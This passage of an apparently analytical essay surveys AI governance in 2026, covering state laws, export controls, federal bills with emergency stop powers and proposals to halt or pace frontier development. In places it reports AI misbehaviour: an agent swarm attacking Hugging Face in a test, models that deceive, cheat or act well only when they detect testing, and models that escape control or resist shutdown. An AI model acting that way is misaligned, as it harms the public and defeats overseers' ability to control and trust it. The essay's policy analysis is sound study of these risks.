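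California can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law therefore has some influence over training, because a developer that has promised to pause at a certain test result can be fined for continuing. The risk of a fine also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this control on deployment with duties to disclose. New York also declined to restrict training. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Singer and colleagues describe as inspired by California's.

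The laws in all three states thus impose duties on development, including reports on internal use, so they cover more than deployment. But they are not early controls, because they do not restrict development.

### Export controls on chips

The strongest law on proliferation restricts chip exports. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to more countries. The rule binds exporters, including foreign companies whose chips depend on American technology. It applies when they ship a chip above a certain performance level, whatever the buyer intends to train, and officials can refuse the licence.

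Chip rentals are harder to control than shipments, because a Chinese company's use of the same chips over the internet, in a data centre abroad, is generally not counted as an export. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a supplier may still need a licence if it knows that the customer will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access.

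A January 2025 rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. This compute threshold would have restricted the spread of models, but not their training. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply.

It has also relaxed its controls on chip exports. Until January 2026, officials refused licences to ship advanced chips to China by default. They then began to consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with conditions such as testing in the United States and a limit on volume. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) said in November that Congress might restrict chip exports again before its newly elected members take their seats.

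The relaxation came while AI models were becoming more capable, which suggests that export policy doesn't depend only on estimates of danger. Officials also weigh Nvidia's sales, relations with China, and the risk of encouraging Chinese chipmakers.

### Who may regulate development

Two federal documents of June 2026 distinguished between building a model and using it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on 2 June, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

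The period is counted back from the first limited release, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Developers can also ask for a decision on a model still under development. But they can decline to take part, and the government cannot delay a release because of what it finds. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, though Congress could still create one.

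Trump's order bears only a limited resemblance to Biden's, although PPC Land describes it as bringing policy full circle in 17 months. Biden's order required companies to report on training, while Trump's invites them to share a model before its release. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the framework is. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) mentions an earlier draft of the order with a 90-day review, which was reportedly shelved after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it.

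Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reports. States could still have regulated how people use AI in hiring, lending or health care.

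The order and a new Colorado law, which replaced duties on developers with duties at deployment, regulate the use of AI and leave development to the developers. AI Central groups the draft with them, which is less accurate. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and undergo an outside audit. The line in Section 121 determined which government could regulate development, and the federal duties applied to developers from the start.

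The federal draft would still have protected development from stricter rules. States could not have passed another SB 1047, and the draft itself mostly required disclosure and audits. Critics objected to the loss of state powers. The consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

### Orders to stop

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It drops the general ban on state laws on AI development. More importantly, it would let the federal government stop the training of AI models.

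The bill, which is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. Duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Extra test for this group | Main duties, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | A public report by the time of release; reports of serious safety incidents |
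| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over three years | A public risk framework; a yearly audit; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, both over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body with access to internal records |

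The spending test matters for companies that spend much more on development than they earn. A start-up that earns $60 million over three years and spends $2 billion on development would be a large developer under this bill, but would fall below California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

The duties can take effect after training. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer gets at least 90 days to publish its framework, and by then it may have finished the training run that made it qualify. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improve.

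Emergency orders are the exception to the emphasis on disclosure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the model would also have to help someone make a weapon, carry out an act such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

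The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final order for 90. Together they could stop a training run for about four and a half months before the Secretary needed new grounds. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, so ignoring both orders throughout could cost it $1.35 billion, which is more than it costs to develop a leading model.

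*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", despite its strong enforcement power. That seems fair, because developers would not need permission to start a run, and officials could use the power only with evidence that danger is close. The bill would give little reassurance to people who think a model may hide its abilities until it is too late, while those who fear that officials will halt useful work on a hunch would have more reason to be satisfied.

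Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside reviews. The government could block a model's release or use only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control posed a near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

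The two bills set the same size of catastrophe as grounds for intervention, but differ on who decides and what they can stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official acts first and a court reviews the order later. Anthropic's draft has a judge decide beforehand, which protects companies against a mistaken order but may delay action in an emergency. If the draft's power covers only release and use, as the law firm's description suggests, it also could not be used to stop a dangerous training run.

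According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a further restriction in an essay published on 30 November. He wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. A newly trained model that advances the frontier could not be used for research on later models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

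The proposal regulates internal use to slow development. It would not stop a company from training a model, selling it, or having people design the next one. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of its research about half the time. The rule would barely affect a company that relies little on AI for its research. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold this power.

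A third approach is to intervene after something has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu supports, would require developers to prepare in advance a way to shut their systems down. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, the act would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use the government's strongest power under the act, ordering a shutdown, only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

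The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the clearest case of early control in Congress. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when someone tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring. Existing models already help with AI research, so the Act's scope depends heavily on how many criteria a model has to meet.

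### The Accord and the California recommendations

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour "during training and deployment", according to the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an outside auditor will both check these controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

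The Accord explicitly covers training, which most laws do not. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and it gives officials no power over a company that neglects it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most risk management was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

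California may go further. On 18 November the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists three main proposals. The state would set minimum standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

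CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't have to please a company to get its business. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

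California does not currently have the shutdown power. Under the proposal, officials could use it only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that an order would take effect immediately, with judicial review afterwards, and that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.

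In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praises the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office instead describes a power to cap it, which is weaker because officials could leave the power unused or set the cap high. A cap would still restrict development more directly than anything in SB 1047, and it would apply whether or not the company released the model.

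None of this is binding. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, when members could introduce new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

Federal law could also override part of it. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside verification and incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier models. That would probably remove California's proposed audits and its 48-hour deadline. Trahan's summary does not list emergency shutdowns or caps on automated research among the blocked subjects, so those might survive, perhaps after a lawsuit. The June draft would have threatened nearly all of the package because it included a general ban on state laws about development.

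### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress while Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

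Several members of the incoming Congress want to restrict development. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Representative-elect William Lawrence has called for a pause on AI development. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has also won a seat in the House, but his federal agenda consists mainly of safety standards, independent verification and fines.

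The president could veto any of these bills, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bills with support from both parties mostly combine disclosure, audits and an emergency power. Such a compromise would let the government stop a training run without requiring developers to get permission before starting one. For now, a bill that pauses development mainly shows what its sponsors want, and is a weaker guide to what the law is likely to become.

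### What a count of laws would miss

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tags documents by theme, including the risks they mention and the governance methods they use. Its entry for Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, has tags for nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies, but a second editor has yet to check the tags.

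The same entry describes the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector, which is reasonable because the order consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. But its most important rule on development bound companies, and anyone who counted only laws addressed to companies would miss it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used language models to classify AGORA's documents, including by stage of the AI life cycle. Such a classification can show how often laws mention training, but a closer reading is needed to tell whether a law restricts training or only requires information about it.

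On this reading, the claim that governance focuses on deployment still holds for powers to block AI development or use. No American or European law written for AI lets officials refuse permission for a frontier training run, while the European Commission can have a model withdrawn and Chinese regulators can suspend a service. Export controls, which act on proliferation, remain the main exception, as they were in 2024.

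The claim is out of date for disclosure duties. European notifications can begin during training, and California requires reports on internal use. The FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations would extend the power to stop a model to these earlier stages, but neither was law at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the main duty | Stage | Strongest power or effect |
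|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Reaching or expecting 10^25 operations; placing the model on the market | Mainly deployment, with some duties during development | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | Offering a service to the public in China | Deployment | Suspend the service |
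| China's research ethics measures | In force since 2023 | Starting a listed kind of project | Development | Refuse approval |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Training, or planning to train, with more than 10^26 operations | Development | Require reports |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Starting to train a covered model; later use or release | Development, internal use and deployment | Prohibit training without safeguards, and release at unreasonable risk |
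| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Starting to train with more than 10^26 operations; internal use; release | All three stages and internal use, by disclosure | Fine a company for breaking disclosure duties or its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Fine a company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Mainly disclosure and outside checks |
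| US chip export controls | In force, relaxed in January 2026 | Shipping a chip above a performance threshold | Proliferation | Refuse a licence |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | A developer's decision to share a model before release | Before deployment | None over a release |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | Qualifying as a large frontier developer | Development and deployment | Require frameworks and audits; block state laws on development |
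| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Starting to train with more than 10^26 operations; release; imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use and deployment | Suspend training, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Qualifying as a large developer; near-term catastrophic risk | Mainly internal use and deployment | Ask a judge to block release or use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Qualifying as a covered company; a catastrophic incident | Mainly deployment | Order a shutdown |
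| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Advanced development; release of superintelligence | Development and deployment | Pause development and prohibit release |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Training or deploying frontier models | Development and deployment | None |
| California's recommendations | Published in November 2026, not binding | Training, release, or imminent catastrophic risk | All stages and internal use | Order a shutdown; cap recursive self-improvement |

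## What people with different views of the danger propose

A bill has to win votes, so it may ask for less than its sponsor wants. Essays, open letters and draft treaties don't have to win votes, and most of them give a view of how dangerous AI is, so their proposals are a more direct test of Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim. If the claim is right, people who expect a catastrophe soon should mostly want limits on development, while people who doubt that one is coming soon should mostly want rules on use.

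### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, has published some of the most detailed plans for stopping AI development. Barnett and Scher, who work there, fear extinction because developers hardly understand how their systems work and have no robust way to control them. They want an international "Halt", a moratorium, possibly lasting decades, on developing and deploying frontier models. This would need an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work on demand.

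*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research into training powerful models on a few scattered chips, for example, would presumably be illegal, because inspectors could not find training runs done this way. People could keep using existing AI applications.

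Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Under Light-Touch, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger would remain:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
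|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and they unsurprisingly favour MIRI's own plan. But even on them, the choice depends on which danger people fear. Someone who fears only misuse has no reason to prefer the Halt to a national project or to threats of sabotage. The Halt also does no better than the present course for someone who mainly fears a lasting dictatorship. The case for it rests mostly on the risks of loss of control and war.

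The main objection is that no major government wants this, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. In September President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Barnett and Scher reply that building an Off Switch does not commit anybody to using it. It would also help against terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control might still want one. This is a fair argument for the Off Switch, but it does not show that a Halt would be worth decades without better AI.

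The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The letter lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so a signature does not show which concern mattered most to the signatory.

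The campaign group ControlAI combines fear of extinction with the nuclear comparison. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the Baruch Plan as a missed chance to avoid decades of nuclear danger and recommends an ambitious international organisation for AI. However, the first steps it suggests are modest measures to build trust, such as shared technical standards, outside audits and shared code repositories. The repositories might spread methods the organisation would later have to contain.

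### Pacing development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", this research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

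The AI developers who signed a call for international coordination to pace automated research differ in their views of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which people must coordinate to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

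In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes the letter's broad support to careful wording. The drafters distinguished preparing to intervene from actually intervening, avoided the word "pause", and did not spell out the existential threats. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of early control, but weak evidence of how much danger each expects.

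Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

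His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, including access to the training process. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would check that they had.

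Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on how useful that time would be, which also mattered more than the level of danger in Gan's and Bostrom's models. Someone could agree with Amodei about the danger and still reject his plan because they expect the research to achieve little.

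In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, Amodei (2026) also asks for broader legal powers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei suggests no figures for these levels, which a qualified agency would set.

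Some critics think this plan is far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Regulators who judge models one at a time may therefore approve dangerous ones, and the companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval".

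Amodei answers that evaluators working inside the company would learn much more than they could from testing the finished model. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have so far received less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. If Westover and Sheffield are right, poor measurement also strengthens the case for a general limit, because a cap on all large training runs does not require anyone to judge each model.

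Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. If not, Mowshowitz argues, competition with China is not Amodei's decisive reason, and he needs a better argument that companies can build superintelligence safely.

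According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to combine slower progress at home with restrictions on chip exports to China and measures against the theft and distillation of models. Without such limits on proliferation, the United States might lose its lead by slowing down. But the same limits make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from AI governance.

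Even people who endorse pacing may want it at different stages. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk backed Amodei's September essay but expected research to continue while companies held back new capabilities from the public, which would be a control on deployment.

### Conditional commitments

Some companies have tried to avoid deciding in advance when to slow down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, according to Outlook India. OpenAI's policy takes the same approach, with "High" and "Critical" levels. Depending on the safeguard, such a policy can restrict development, internal use or deployment.

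People with very different expectations of danger can agree on a conditional rule. Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will be able to help make biological weapons within a year, and another puts it at 5%. Both can accept a rule that training must stop if a test shows this ability, the second because they think the rule is unlikely to stop any training. Support for such a rule therefore reveals little about how much danger a person expects.

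Competition makes it hard for a company to keep such a promise alone. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This is understandable, since a cautious company may lose customers, investors and staff without making the world much safer. But it means safeguards may disappear when several companies are taking risks at once.

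Amodei now proposes putting the thresholds into law so that they bind every developer. This would remove the excuse that a rival is cheating, at least among companies in the same country. It would not solve the problem of models that behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Mowshowitz doubts that a legal duty to assess risk will have much effect on a company determined to comply only on paper. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's SB 53 and a separate policy that it treats as its real one.

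### Limiting spread and buying time

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect grave danger but do not propose a general halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they compare AI with nuclear weapons and recommend keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other hostile groups. They would rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers, each of which could threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Their plan combines controls on proliferation with a threat against development, and it does not require a treaty.

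Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. Security at an AI project would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the model, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and sabotage it. That balance might exist while training needs many thousands of chips in visible places, but it may not last if developers learn to use fewer chips or hide them. An act of sabotage might also start a war. Supporters can reply that rivals will threaten one another whether or not anyone recommends it, and that clear expectations make escalation less likely.

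Falling training costs make any limit on the spread of AI harder to maintain. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of training a model of given ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over three years. Kembery therefore wants governments to look beyond large data centres, which could also mean regulating access to models, overseeing scattered computing power in ways that protect privacy, and keeping some dangerous ideas secret. He warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power, and that policymakers would have little information to act on.

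Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that limits on spread only buy time to adapt, because a dangerous ability that first appears in one expensive model will later be widely available. In the example above, society would have about three years to prepare before developers with $1 million had the ability. Longer controls are of little use if nobody strengthens hospitals, software or laboratories in the meantime.

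Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that it will suddenly escape human control. They oppose non-proliferation because it is hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few organisations, whose failure could then harm everyone. They prefer to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI once it has spread.

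Whether resilience is enough depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which differs between fields. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send a fix to millions of computers, but nobody can update people's immune systems that quickly. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone, but not to building it. Better disease surveillance would be useful even if governments also restricted dangerous models.

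Resilience and early control can also support each other. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry might have to slow development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who take this view want early control in order to make later safeguards work, and they may want it for only a few years.

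### Regulating use

A 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers makes a detailed case for regulating AI by its uses. The commentators are unsure whether AI will help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They compare AI to advanced physics degrees, which also make such weapons easier to build but which nobody regulates like weapons. They would rely on the existing bodies that oversee medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and on international standards for safe use.

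The comparison with physics degrees is weak because a degree takes years and benefits one person, whereas anyone can copy a published model within hours. A medicines agency can stop a hospital from using an unsafe diagnostic tool, but it can't stop a terrorist from using a downloaded model. The commentators could answer that early control won't stop the terrorist either if similar models keep spreading. Someone terrified of AI could accept that argument, because it is about whether control can work rather than how dangerous AI is.

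Governor Newsom used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later supported limits on automated AI research. The same official may therefore prefer to regulate use in one situation and development in another.

Companies that favour open-weight models argue that closed models are not automatically safe, because someone may steal them or they may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft led a letter making this case, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which Willison quotes. Its 235 signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, later, OpenAI. They also argue that a few closed providers would be "single points of failure", and that open weights let many more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

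The signatories thus accept that AI is dangerous and claim that limiting its spread would make it more dangerous. Their argument is fairly convincing for flaws that researchers can repair, but much less convincing for a model that can help make a biological weapon, since the researchers who discover this cannot recall the copies already released. Anthropic did not sign. In its response, Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful AI in authoritarian countries, but denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. The two sides disagreed more openly about distillation, which the signatories defended as a normal technique and Anthropic wanted to restrict when it is done on an industrial scale.

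OpenAI joined this letter and also endorsed the employees' letter on pacing. The two positions are consistent, since a company can favour open weights today and a slowdown of automated research later. Neither letter alone is enough to classify OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent of early control.

### Exceptions to the pattern

MIRI and the commentators in AI Frontiers fit the claim well. Several other authors do not.

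Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more of it, as iron tools helped smiths produce iron. In strong recursion, an AI would plan and carry out the development of its successor without practical human control. The author wants laws against strong recursion and supports audits and embedded evaluators, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

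METR recently found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The author considers this weak recursion, because people probably still choose the tasks, but thinks it could significantly increase the danger from hacking, biology and chemistry. The author does not think this justifies a ban, because the same progress could produce new medicines and materials, and because companies need AI to monitor other AI and improve its safety.

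Amodei makes nearly the same distinction between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them, but he wants his speed limit to apply even if people remain in charge. His proposal exempts safety work, which partly answers Hyperdimensional's objection. However, research into how models work can make them more capable as well as safer, so a company could probably describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

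People can be very afraid of AI without having decided what governments should restrict. In Noahpinion's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economics writer Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within the next decade or two by designing viruses. Yet he had not taken a position on pacing, and instead published an analysis by the Institute for Progress that recommends low-regret steps to prepare for a slowdown that may prove unnecessary.

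Fear of a rival can even lead to faster development. Barnett and Scher base their US National Project on earlier writing by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In that scenario, the government tries to win the race because it considers AI too powerful to leave to an adversary. As with the hydrogen bomb, a government has more reason to get the technology first if it expects it to be more powerful.

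Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology because mistakes may be catastrophic and irreversible. But he mainly recommends audits, incident reports, staged release and export controls, and suspects that traditional treaties would be too slow for software.

Some people also want early control for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters want to keep humans in charge of AI, was signed by the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as by Pause AI and ControlAI. The unions may care more about their members' work than about extinction, although their signatures don't prove it. The Irish data regulator is a clearer case, because it restricted training data out of concern for privacy.

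### One author over eleven months

Amodei has written several proposals in one year, so readers can see whether he moved towards earlier control as his concern grew.

| Time | Danger he stressed | What he wanted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Reckless and possibly deceptive AI | Transparency laws as a first step | Disclosure, without a limit at any stage |
| Before September 2026 | AI advancing much faster than politics | Government power to intervene in the use of dangerous systems | Deployment |
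| September 2026 | AI speeding up its own development; the attack on Hugging Face | Slower progress and embedded evaluators | Development |
| November 2026 | The same acceleration, at a "most treacherous stretch" | Power to block training, internal use and release | Development, internal use and deployment |

The January position comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The next comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with its proposal as described by Outlook India. The sequence fits the claim, but Amodei's view of how large the danger was changed less than his view of how soon it would come. In January he was already writing about AI that deceives people. By September he thought that progress had accelerated and that a much more damaging attack might be months away. His case therefore supports a link between early control and imminent danger more than one between early control and existential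 danger.

Current models had also become more useful for safety research, and Anthropic's commercial position had improved. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on all developers might protect its lead. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he does not think companies should decide how fast the industry moves. Amodei can reply that Anthropic has delayed its own next model, which a company interested only in profit might not have done. The commercial motive does not determine whether the proposal is good, but it makes it less certain that fear alone changed his mind.

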